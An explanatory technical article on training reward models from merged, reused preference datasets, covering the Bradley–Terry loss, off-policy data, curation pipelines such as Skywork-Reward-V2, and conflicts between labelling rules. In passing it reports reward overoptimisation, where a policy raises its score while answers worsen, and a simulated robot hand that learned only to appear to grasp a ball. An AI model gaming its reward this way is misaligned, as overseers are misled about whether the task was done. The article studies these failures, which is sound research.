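# Training Reward Models on Reused Preference Data: Merged Datasets, Distribution Shift and Reward Errors

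## Reward models and the preference data they learn from

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score meant to reflect how much people would prefer that response. Developers of large language models use these scores to train a model, to pick the best of several answers it has produced, or to filter data. They need a learned score because nobody can write a formula for what makes a summary good or an explanation clear. People can compare two answers, though, which is much easier than writing a good one from scratch. So developers collect comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and then adjust the language model until its answers score well. The last step uses reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and shifts towards those that earned a high reward. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human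 feedback (RLHF).

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) wrote that reward modeling is appealing because it separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. In their scheme, the user keeps giving feedback while the system trains. Teams now often merge several existing datasets instead, in which other people compared responses written by other models, and fit a reward model to the combined data. They then use it to score responses from a language model that contributed nothing to that data, which raises the practical question of how far to trust the scores.

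### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label marking which response someone preferred. Practitioners call the preferred response "chosen" and the other "rejected". The label only ranks the two responses relative to each other. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that both responses may be correct, or both wrong, and a model can still learn from the pair.

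Many preference pairs are derived from more detailed judgements. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training recipe became standard, labellers ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Anthropic's early labellers used an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, but Lambert recounts that the developers reduced each rating to a choice between the two before training.

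To get from labels to scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden strength r, and that the chance of response A winning against response B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose a reward model scores two responses to the same prompt at 2.0 and 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that people would pick the first response about 82 times in 100. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. In practice that means minimising the average, over all pairs, of

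loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss on this pair is −log 0.82, or about 0.2, if the annotator preferred the first response, and −log 0.18, or about 1.7, if the annotator preferred the second. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the scores is proportional to one minus the probability that the model gave to the recorded label, which is 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second. Pairs where the model disagrees with the label therefore change the model more than pairs where it agrees, even when the label is wrong.

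The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 give the same probability and loss as 2.0 and 0.5. The constant added to both scores can vary from prompt to prompt, because the two responses in a pair share a prompt and the constant cancels. A reward model therefore learns how responses to the same prompt compare, but its training pairs provide no information about whether an answer scoring 3 on a cooking question is better than one scoring 1 on a tax question. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) recentred every reward model in their experiments, setting the starting language model's average score to zero, so that they could compare the reward models.

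Most uses of a reward model stay within this limit because they compare answers to the same prompt. Rejection sampling, in which a developer fine-tunes a language model on its own highest-scoring answers, does not always do so. One variant that Lambert describes keeps the highest-scoring answers across all prompts, so the arbitrary part of the score affects which prompts stay in the training data.

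Reward models are usually evaluated by pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the model scores the preferred response higher. Random guessing achieves 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, compares one correct response with three wrong ones in most of its tests, which lowers the guessing rate to 25% and makes a weak model less likely to score well by luck. Accuracy ignores the size of the score difference, so a correct ordering by 1.5 points counts the same as one by 0.1. It also depends on both the reward model and the test pairs, so a figure measured on one language model's responses may not hold for another's.

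### From labelled pairs to a trained policy

The standard pipeline starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. Pretraining on large amounts of text produces a model that continues the text it is given, and supervised fine-tuning on prompts with good example answers trains it to answer prompts. The fine-tuned model is the first version of the policy, the reinforcement-learning term for the model being trained, and a frozen copy of it serves as the reference model.

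The next step is to collect labelled pairs of responses. In the textbook version, which Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) set out formally in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the fine-tuned model writes both responses to each prompt and a human annotator picks one. The reward model also begins as a language model, usually the same fine-tuned one. Developers add a small linear layer that maps the model's internal state at the end of the response to a single number, then train the resulting model with the loss above.

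In each round of policy training, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm updates the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that made RLHF popular, limits how much the policy changes in a single update. It also trains another model, the value function, to predict the policy's expected reward on a given prompt. PPO compares each response's reward with this prediction, so a constant added to the reward of every response to a prompt cancels out here too.

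The policy does not pursue the reward model's score alone. It pursues

score − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model).

The second term is the KL penalty, which is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's. The divergence is the average, over responses generated by the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. If the policy is four times as likely as the reference model to give a certain answer, the logarithm is about 1.39, and with β set to 0.1 the penalty for that answer is about 0.14 points.

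Ackermann and colleagues explain that the penalty is meant to keep the policy near the responses the reward model was trained on, because the reward model becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from them, and a policy that moves too far can score higher while its answers get worse. This reasoning assumes that the reference model wrote the responses in the training pairs. If they come from a merged collection of other models' responses, the penalty still keeps the policy close to the reference model, but this no longer guarantees that the policy stays close to the training data.

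A developer can also use a reward model without changing the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Selection shifts the distribution of outputs, as training does. Gao and colleagues compute the KL divergence from the original policy as log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.8 for 16 responses and about 5.9 for 1,000. Since the divergence grows only with the logarithm of N, best-of-N stays fairly close to the original policy, and it needs no training run, which makes it a convenient way to test reward models.

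Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model, raising the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones. It also uses the Bradley–Terry loss, but replaces the reward model's score with β times the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model.

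### Scores and written verdicts

The reward models described so far are scalar, meaning they take in text and output one number. A generative reward model is a language model that reads the prompt, the responses and instructions for judging them, then writes a verdict, often with an explanation first. Developers may train a model for this task or prompt a general-purpose one, which is known as "LLM-as-a-judge".

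Neither scalar reward models nor judge models have a clear lead. In Malik and colleagues' 2025 results, the best overall score, 84.1, went to Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters. The best judge model, a 72-billion-parameter version of LMUnit, scored 82.1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model working as a judge, scored 79.5 overall but 89.8 on mathematics, where the Skywork model scored 77.6. Both prompted judges and scalar reward models can draw on the underlying model's general knowledge, but a scalar model learns about preferences in particular from its preference pairs, so the make-up of those pairs matters more to its performance.

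### Offline, borrowed and outdated data

Offline preference data are pairs collected before training that stay fixed while the policy changes. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts offline RLHF, which has only such a fixed set, with online RLHF, which gathers more preferences during training. "Offline" describes when the data were collected, not which model wrote the responses, though discussions of RLHF often conflate the two.

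On-policy data consist of responses that the current policy generated and someone then labelled. A fixed dataset can be on-policy when training begins. For *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) built an offline set of 300,000 comparisons in which every response came from their reference policy, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. A policy initialized from that model therefore starts training with on-policy data.

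Preference data built from another model's responses are off-policy from the start of training, even if the responses and labels are new. Lambert gives the example of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025. Their developers took the chosen responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model. They based this choice on a theory called delta learning, which holds that the contrast between the chosen and rejected responses matters more than which models wrote them. But they used the pairs for DPO-style training, and it does not follow that a reward model trained on such pairs would score a third model's answers well.

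Data from an earlier version of the same policy are a milder case. Every update makes the old pairs a little less representative, but the model that wrote them is still similar to the one being trained. Strictly speaking, pairs stop being on-policy at the next update, though Lambert notes that people who work with preference data use the term more loosely, for responses from the current family of models. Teams that can afford it collect new data in rounds as the policy changes. Meta, for example, gathered preference data for its Llama 2 models in 14 stages.

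### Why teams reuse old comparisons

Cost is the most obvious reason to reuse preference data. Lambert, who has run such projects, estimates that collecting human data well costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. In his example, a small contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000 and delivers weekly batches over six weeks. The early batches are used largely for calibration and are more likely to be discarded. Specialised work such as mathematics or coding must be booked weeks ahead, and new teams may wait longer because vendors favour large and famous customers. If the model turns out badly during the contract, the team keeps paying for comparisons of its responses.

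An existing dataset is available immediately and often free, but there is little public human preference data to choose from. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and the largest recent human datasets released for models are those in NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. AI judges labeled much of the other public preference data, including UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset in which a language model rated other models' answers.

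The need for large datasets also encourages reuse. Gao and colleagues found that reward models of all sizes did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and that all of them improved with more data beyond that point. A team that can pay for only 1,000 new comparisons has good reason to add 100,000 that someone else has collected.

A team that reuses preference data gives up the match between the data and its own policy. Models differ in phrasing and structure, and Lambert argues that pairs from a closely related model make the reward more robust on the kinds of outputs where training will optimise against it. He also concedes that the need for on-policy data "is not well documented". Part of the evidence comes from company reports of successful training in several rounds, which do not isolate the cause. The team also gives up control of the labelling rules.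 Instead of agreeing with a vendor on long instructions that cover priorities and corner cases, it inherits another team's instructions, often without being able to read them.

### The gold reward model as a stand-in for people

Measuring how well a reward model tracks human preference takes many human labels, and repeating the measurement as a policy changes takes far more. Gao and colleagues avoided this with a substitute that much later work has adopted. They treated the scores of a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as the ground truth. This "gold" reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels and kept the rest for testing. This let them optimise a policy against a proxy and measure the policy's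 gold score at any point without collecting more human labels.

Later experiments keep the design but use larger models. Aouad and colleagues use a 70-billion-parameter gold model built on Llama 3.3 and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They sample 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and split them into 300 pairs per prompt. Ackermann and colleagues use the same idea to measure accuracy, which they define as how often the learned reward model and the gold model agree on pairs of responses from the current policy. They defend the setup by arguing that a small network imitating a large one resembles a large network imitating human preferences, which are more complicated still.

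Every such number measures agreement with another model, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work. Human annotators sometimes choose answers that only appear to do what they wanted, as in an early experiment where a simulated robot hand learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. A setup that defines the label as the truth cannot detect such errors. Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models correlate with one another. A proxy and its gold model may share errors that people would not make, in which case the experiment overstates how reliable the proxy would be with human judges. Pairing a Llama-based gold model with Qwen proxies probably reduces the similarity, though nobody has shown by how much.

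Gold-model experiments can isolate the effect of unfamiliar responses quite cleanly, but they contain no conflict between labelling rules unless the experimenter builds one in. A gold model labels every pair by one rule, whereas merged human data comes from annotators who worked under different instructions. Aouad and colleagues also ran a version with random noise in the labels, but such noise differs from disagreement between annotators because it has no direction and averages out over enough pairs.

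## How large preference collections are assembled and filtered

Most public preference collections draw on the same dozen or so datasets. To build a large training set, a team downloads several, converts them to preference pairs in one format, discards pairs that look unreliable and merges the rest. The datasets differ in who wrote the responses and who labelled them, and those differences carry over into the merged collection.

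### The main ingredients

The table lists the datasets that appear most often. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives the number of pairs in ten open datasets, and *OpenGenAlign* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives sizes for several more.

| Dataset | Year | Size | Who wrote the responses | Who labelled them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | 2022 | 161,000 pairs, of which 115,000 on helpfulness | An early Claude model with 52 billion parameters | Human annotators |
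| Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) | 2022 | 93,000 pairs after filtering | Reddit users | Reddit users, by voting |
| UltraFeedback | 2023 | 64,000 prompts, up to 340,000 pairs | Many language models, four per prompt | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 (NVIDIA) | 2024 | 10,000 pairs | Language models | Human annotators |
| HelpSteer3 (NVIDIA) | 2025 | 40,000 pairs | Language models | Human annotators |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 2024 | 27,000 pairs after filtering | Open-source chatbots | Human experts |
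| Chatbot Arena releases | 2024–2025 | 55,000 and 100,000 comparisons | Many language models, two per prompt | Visitors to the website |
| Tulu 3 mixtures (Allen Institute for AI) | 2024 | About 270,000 pairs in the smallest version | Many language models | Mostly a language-model judge |

The size of a preference dataset depends on whether one counts prompts, responses or pairs. UltraFeedback has about 64,000 prompts with four responses each, enough for about 380,000 pairs, and Dong and colleagues obtained 340,000 after leaving out ties and noisy examples. Those pairs all derive from GPT-4's ratings of about 250,000 individual responses, so they overlap heavily and contain a good deal less information than 340,000 separate comparisons would.

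The term "human-labelled" also covers several kinds of label. In SHP, each prompt is a Reddit post, the two responses are comments on it, and the preferred comment is the one more readers voted for. PKU-SafeRLHF has separate labels for helpfulness and safety. HelpSteer2's annotators rated each response on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, so a developer who wants a single preference label has to decide which ratings to use.

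### Merging datasets into one collection

Preference-700K is one of the most widely used large collections. Dong and colleagues assembled it from open datasets to train a reward model. They wanted fresh feedback over several rounds of training a language model but could not afford human annotators, so they used the reward model instead. When a prompt had several scored responses, they formed every pair except ties. From SHP they took only pairs in which one comment's score was more than twice the other's, and at most five pairs per post. They also removed conversations with empty turns, examples whose labels conflicted with other fields in the dataset, and pairs with nearly equal scores, where the preference is often noise. The filtering deleted about 10% of the data.

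The merged data are less varied than the list of ten sources suggests. UltraFeedback supplies 40% of the 849,000 pairs in their table, and GPT models labelled about two-thirds of the total. The contents also vary between versions. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists eight sources for the same project's mixture, without the code feedback and the small mathematics set, and its counts total about 796,000 pairs. Anyone who reuses the collection should check which version they have.

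Adding sources seems to help in areas that a narrower mixture leaves out. Dong and colleagues compared reward models trained on their full collection and on an earlier mixture of HH-RLHF, SHP, UltraFeedback and summarisation data, using RewardBench, a benchmark of labelled pairs on chat, safety and reasoning. Accuracy on the safety pairs was 55.0% for the model trained on the narrow mixture and 87.8% for the one trained on the full collection. But they trained the narrow-mixture model from Llama 2 and the other from the newer Llama 3, so only part of the difference is due to the data.

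In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) filtered pairs from open datasets down to 80,000, about a tenth of the size of Preference-700K. They trained a 27-billion-parameter reward model on this set, and it took first place on RewardBench. The Skywork 80K set has since become a standard source of preference data.

Merging usually reduces each example to the conversation, the chosen response and the rejected response. It often drops the name of the model that wrote each response, sampling settings such as temperature, and the instructions given to labellers. The summary table in *RLHF Workflow* lists the source of the responses only as "LLM" or "Human", so Anthropic's early Claude model and the varied models behind UltraFeedback get the same entry. Without the model names, a developer cannot easily tell how much the old responses differ from those of the policy that the reward model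 will score. Merging can also discard the strength of a preference, as when HelpSteer3's ratings from −3 to 3 become a plain choice between two responses.

Researchers still train new reward models on these sets. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) collected about 109,000 pairs from the Skywork 80K set, HelpSteer3 and two sets of mathematics and code preferences, then kept only the pairs where a large Qwen model's verdict matched the recorded label. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) combined 12,000 pairs from HelpSteer3, which includes written critiques by human annotators, with 48,000 from the Skywork set, HH-RLHF, Tulu 3 and three smaller datasets. A reward model trained on this mixture still learns partly from HH-RLHF answers that a Claude prototype wrote in 2022 or earlier.

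### Skywork-Reward-V2 step by step

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how to clean such data. The team gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. Over 99% of the pairs contain prompts or responses written by a language model, and over 95% are in English. Coding tasks and requests for information make up more than 70% of the prompts. The team had first tried to keep the prompts and generate new responses, but could not afford to do so at this scale.

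Before each round of work, they deleted duplicates and removed any pair whose prompt shared a 13-word sequence with a benchmark prompt. The second check matters because many public datasets and benchmarks draw on the same prompts, and a reward model trained on some of a benchmark's prompts would score too well on it.

The first stage covered about one million pairs in eight rounds, starting from the Skywork 80K set. For each pair, language models wrote a short description that recorded the type of task, whether the preference was objective, how controversial it was, what the user would want from a good answer, and how to judge that pair. The guidance on judging served as the labelling instructions that the merged data lacked.

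Human annotators then used these descriptions to label some of the pairs. They could consult search engines and language models, and had to search the web for factual questions, but they had to make the final decision themselves. The team reserved these human-verified pairs for testing and for guiding the language models that labelled a separate training set.

In each round, the team trained a reward model on the machine-labelled pairs and picked the version that did best on the human-verified ones. For each human-verified pair, they then noted p, the probability that the reward model gave to the human label, and retrieved similar pairs from the unchecked pool. They retrieved up to eight if p was 0.5 or less, meaning that the model had got the pair wrong or was undecided, and otherwise up to 8 × (1 − p), rounded up. A pair with p = 0.7 brought in up to three new ones, and a pair with p =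 0.95 brought in at most one. The new data therefore concentrated on cases that resembled the model's mistakes.

Several language models labelled the retrieved pairs. For each pair, every model received up to eight similar human-verified pairs as examples. Each model labelled the same pair repeatedly, and the team combined the results across models so that no single model's bias would decide the label. The team then added the newly labelled pairs to the training set and began the next round.

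The second stage extended the process to the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human labelling. The best reward model from the first stage scored each pair. Pairs whose recorded label received a probability above 0.5 were kept without further checks, and the rest went to the language-model judges. This test is lenient, because a pair passes even if the model scores the preferred response only slightly higher than the other.

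The team also trained a separate reward model on the human-verified pairs alone. As a further filter, they kept a pair only if its original label agreed with this model and with either the judges or the best reward model from the first stage. In the end they kept 26 million pairs and discarded 14 million.

Liu and colleagues trained eight reward models on the result. The strongest has 8 billion parameters and averages 85.8 over seven reward-model benchmarks, while the best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averages 73.8. At a smaller scale, they estimate that $50,000 would pay for more than a million curated pairs, assuming 50 cents for a human label and one to five cents for a machine label. That is a tenth of the price of the small vendor contract in Lambert's example, although the team would be cleaning other models' responses, while the vendor would label its own.

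### Which parts of the pipeline mattered

Liu and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that leave out one component to measure its contribution, using an early version of the collection with 16 million pairs. The table gives average benchmark scores for reward models trained on different versions of the data from the first stage.

| Training data | At the start | After round 4 | After round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
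| All pairs with their original labels | 70.0 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Pairs filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with flipped labels | 73.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| Pairs filtered by language models and a reward model, without human guidance | 71.0 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with flipped labels | 70.5 | 72.0 | 74.5 |

Uncurated data improved the reward model little in the first stage and not at all in the second, where adding another 12 million unfiltered pairs left it no better than the model trained on the initial seed data. With curated data, scores kept rising as the collection grew, and the largest gains came in the second stage, which added the most pairs.

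A more detailed experiment covered only the first round. Filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points to the score, which could easily be chance, while filtering by human annotators added 2.3 points. Giving the language models similar human-labelled pairs as examples raised their contribution by 0.9 points, less than the gain from human annotators but at almost no extra cost.

Human annotators improved the starting reward model by only 0.4 points when they saw just the conversation and the two responses. The gain was 1.1 points with the machine-written descriptions, and 3.2 points with search engines, language models and the full set of rules. Each condition used a different batch of pairs, and reward models trained on the three batches before curation had differed by up to 0.6 points. The choice of batch could therefore explain the 0.4-point gain, but the 3.2-point gain is well outside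 that range.

The benefit of careful selection shows up early in training. An 8-billion-parameter model overtook the best earlier open model with only 1.8% of the 16-million-pair curated mixture, or about 290,000 pairs. UltraFeedback alone supplies more pairs than that to Preference-700K.

The team got a more surprising gain by swapping "chosen" and "rejected" in pairs that had failed the filter and putting them back into the training data. In the final version, this raised the strongest model's average from 85.8 to 88.6. Without human guidance, it made almost no difference (see the last two rows of the table), presumably because the unguided filter was much worse at identifying wrong labels. Liu and colleagues did not check the flipped pairs thoroughly and warn that some discarded pairs may have been correct and useful.

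### Filtering by a reward model's own agreement

A filter that keeps only the pairs whose labels match a reward model's ranking can entrench that model's errors. For example, a model that overrates long answers will tend to rank a long, wrong answer above a short, correct one, even when the label favours the short one. If the filter removes such pairs, the next reward model is trained on fewer examples that could correct the bias, and if it flips their labels, the next model learns the bias directly. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the same filtered collection would still be high.

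To test for this, Liu and colleagues asked people to judge samples of the pairs that the second stage had kept or flipped. People agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the flipped ones. Agreement depended heavily on which reward models did the filtering. With the two older Skywork models, people agreed with about 70% of the kept labels and about 60% of the flipped ones, so roughly four in ten flips would have replaced a good label with a bad one. Requiring both older models to agree worked no better than using the larger one alone. Both come from the 2024 Skywork project and probably share many mistakes.

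These figures support anchoring the filter in human labels, but many errors remain. If the sample is representative, people would reject the labels on about one in seven of the kept pairs, or 3.6 million of the 26 million. The filter kept these errors because its reward models make them too, so they will not average out as random mistakes do.

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared five open preference datasets and scored every pair with FsfairX, a reward model by Dong and colleagues. FsfairX ranked the chosen response higher in only 70–80% of pairs in Tulu, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and ORPO, a general-purpose mixture. Agreement was higher on a set of code preferences, where errors are easier to see. FsfairX disagreed with at least a fifth of UltraFeedback's labels, even though it had probably trained on many of them as part of Preference-700K. Some of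 those labels are surely wrong, but disagreement alone doesn't show whether the label or the reward model is mistaken, and neither do the similar results from a second reward model.

Djuhera and colleagues then built a mixture, UltraMix, from the best parts of all five datasets. They found that filtering by reward-model scores alone or by prompt quality alone was not enough, so they combined the two and also considered task type. UltraMix is 30% smaller than the Tulu mixture, the strongest of the five, and gives better results on key benchmarks. These results support careful selection in general, but they come from policies trained directly with DPO, so they do not show how a reward model trained on UltraMix would perform.

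Almost all the scores for the Skywork models come from fixed benchmarks, where the reward model ranks responses collected in advance. Across 31 leading open reward models, Liu and colleagues found that a rise in RewardBench score from about 80 to above 90 did not reliably bring better results on other benchmarks. They also found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data, so many high scores need not reflect many independent successes.

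The appendix of *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports results for policies based on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, trained with different reward models and evaluated on four chat benchmarks. The Llama policy averaged 33.2 after supervised fine-tuning and 40.9 after reinforcement learning with the best reward model trained on the 26 million pairs. With the older 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, the average fell to 31.6. The Qwen policy rose from 40.0 to 52.3 with the new reward model and to 45.9 with the older one.

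The curated data thus helped the reward model judge responses written by the policies, which no fixed benchmark can show. However, the prompts came from the same pool as the preference pairs, so they were similar to those the reward model had seen in training. The final benchmark scores also do not show whether the reward model's score kept rising after the quality of the answers had levelled off.

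### More pairs or better pairs

Liu and colleagues also trained one reward model on each of about 40 public datasets, using the same recipe, and another on all of them together. The table shows a selection of the results. Its three score columns are, in order, accuracy on human votes from Chatbot Arena, RewardBench 2 score, and the average over seven benchmarks.

| Training data | Arena votes | RewardBench 2 | Average |
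|---|---|---|---|
| All datasets combined | 65.5 | 65.8 | 68.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 64.4 | 64.7 | 68.8 |
| Preference-700K | 63.6 | 64.0 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 3 mixture (smallest version) | 63.9 | 64.8 | 68.7 |
| HelpSteer3 | 65.5 | 65.9 | 68.2 |
| HelpSteer2 | 61.5 | 56.8 | 63.6 |
| Chatbot Arena, 100,000 comparisons | 69.4 | 52.2 | 61.7 |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness and red-teaming part | 41.9 | 31.3 | 44.8 |

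The combined data did no better than UltraFeedback alone. It scored slightly below the best single entry, a mixture made for the OLMo 2 language model, which averaged 69.4. Preference-700K adds several hundred thousand pairs to UltraFeedback but did not average higher. HelpSteer3 came within a point of the combined data with only 40,000 pairs. Size still matters for smaller datasets, and HelpSteer2, with 10,000 pairs, scored several points lower.

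The ranking of the datasets also depends on the test. The Chatbot Arena data gave the best accuracy of any dataset on Arena votes but did poorly on RewardBench 2. A reward model learns the preferences of whoever labelled its data, so it scores best on a benchmark with similar labels. In the most extreme case, a reward model trained on the HH-RLHF harmlessness pairs predicted Arena votes worse than random guessing, which suggests that the two labelling rules conflict.

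Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, studied scale in a cleaner setting, using human votes from a single source. They first collected 800,000 pairs each from StackExchange, Reddit and Quora, treating the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites for specialists, gave the best reward model on all five sets of tests. A model trained only on pairs from its mathematics site did about as well on general preferences. They then trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million StackExchange pairs and tracked the loss on 12 test sets.

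More data helped most on adversarial tests, in which the worse response is well written but contains a planted error or drifts off topic. Loss on these tests fell steadily at every model size. On objective tests, such as mathematics, code and factual knowledge, the benefit depended on model size. The 72-billion-parameter model improved on all of them, the 7-billion-parameter model improved on some and got worse on others, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on none.

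On subjective tests, more data did not help at any model size. The loss soon levelled off or rose, whether the labels came from Chatbot Arena visitors, HelpSteer2's annotators or GPT-4. Wang and colleagues attribute part of this to style. Early in training, the model was right in 82% of the pairs where people had preferred the longer answer, but in only 57% of those where they had preferred the shorter one. With more data, its accuracy on the second group caught up and it relied less on length, so it agreed less with test labels that favour length and formatting. After the scores were corrected for style, the largest model had an advantage, but more training data still brought no gain. Wang and colleagues leave open why.

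The WorldPM result limits what one can conclude from the Skywork ablations. More data alone can improve a reward model if the pairs come from one source with fairly consistent votes and the test questions have right answers. The 12 million uncurated pairs in the Skywork experiment came from dozens of sources, and language models had labelled much of the data. WorldPM also measured loss on individual test sets, while the Skywork ablations measured average accuracy.

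Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter reward models on three ordinary preference sets: about 7,000 pairs from HelpSteer2, 100,000 from UltraFeedback and 800,000 from a large merged collection by the RLHFlow project, which also produced Preference-700K. Without forum pretraining, accuracy on mathematics was 71.0%, 71.8% and 79.0% respectively. The largest collection gave better accuracy on most tests, but on a test of harmlessness the order reversed, with 72.7%, 69.7% and 62.9%.

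Starting from the forum-trained model helped most when the second dataset was small. On a test with deliberately misleading answers, it raised accuracy from 78.9% to 86.6% with the smaller dataset, HelpSteer2, and from 83.4% to 85.7% with the 800,000 merged pairs.

A later NVIDIA project found no lasting benefit from this pretraining. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained their reward model on only 82,000 pairs. About 10,000 came from HelpSteer2 and 36,000 from HelpSteer3, after they had removed pairs that annotators rated as equal. They generated the rest by having the weaker of two DeepSeek models write the chosen response and the stronger one write the rejected response. They gave the stronger model a slightly altered prompt, so that it produced a polished reply to the wrong question. In Olmo 3's data, by contrast, the stronger model wrote the chosen responses.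 Having the stronger model write the rejected responses makes the pairs harder, because the reward model cannot succeed by favouring the stronger model's responses.

With this small mixture of 82,000 pairs, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 95.2 on RewardBench. The same model, first trained on WorldPM's 15 million forum pairs, learned faster initially but finished at 94.1. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the small mixture scored 92.0, so the size of the underlying model made more difference than the extra data. Nemotron-Cascade also cautions that although reward models with low RewardBench scores usually led to poor policies, the one with the highest score did not always lead to the best policy.

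## What goes wrong when datasets with different labelling rules are merged

Merging datasets can damage a reward model even when every response it scores resembles its training data. Suppose one team asked annotators which response was more useful, and another team asked which was safer. For a question about picking locks, the two groups of annotators may label the same pair of responses in opposite ways. The merged dataset contains both labels but often doesn't record which criterion each one used. The reward model has to give each response a single score, so it cannot match both labels.

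Such conflicts can be very common. In one test, *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) scored the same responses with two small reward models, one trained on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and the other on the harmlessness part. The models put only 26% of response pairs in the same order, while two unrelated scores would agree on about half. No single ranking can match both models on the other 74%.

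### How one score averages conflicting labels

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that influenced a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the labelling rule or the annotator's identity. They proved that a Bradley–Terry model fit to such labels ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule which here is each response's average win rate against the others. The proof assumes that all pairs are compared equally often, that there are unlimited labels, and that the reward model can give any response any score.

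The result follows from the point at which training settles. At the best fit, the wins that the model predicts for each response a must add up to the wins in the data:

Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ p(a, b),

where both sums run over every other response b, and p(a, b) is the share of labels that prefer a to b. A higher-scoring response always has a larger total on the left, so the scores must come out in the same order as the win rates.

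For example, take a risky question with three possible replies: A answers in full, B gives a cautious partial answer, and C refuses. Helpfulness labels, 60% of the total, rank the replies A, B, C. Safety labels, the other 40%, rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others in 60% of labels, so its average win rate is 0.6. B beats A in 40% of labels and C in all of them, which averages 0.7. The average for C is 0.2. B gets the highest score, although 60% of labels prefer A to B. (Siththaranjan and colleagues also count a response's comparison with itself as half a win, which changes the averages but not their order.)

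Solving the equation gives scores of about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. The table compares the labels with the predictions from these scores.

| Comparison | Labels preferring the first reply | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The model ranks A and B in the wrong order because B's single score must also fit its perfect record against C. The model's ranking agrees with 67% of the labels, while the ranking A, B, C would agree with 73%. When labels follow conflicting rules, minimising the Bradley–Terry loss does not necessarily maximise pairwise accuracy.

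B is arguably a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But the outcome depends on the pool of replies as well as on people's preferences. Without C, A beats B by 60 to 40. Comparing A with B more often also helps A. The two tie when the data contain twice as many A–B pairs as A–C or B–C pairs, and A leads when the proportion is higher. In a merged collection, these proportions are mostly a by-product of which models each team sampled and how it formed pairs.

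The choice of comparisons does less harm when every label follows the same rule. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studies pairs whose chosen response is the best of N samples from a model. It assumes that one underlying reward decides every label and that the rejected response is an independent sample. Under these assumptions, and with unlimited data, the fitted scores rank responses exactly as the underlying reward does. Changing N or the model that wrote the responses changes the gaps between scores but not their order. In practice, developers usually take both responses from the same N samples. For that case, the paper shows only that the fit approaches the ideal one as N grows.

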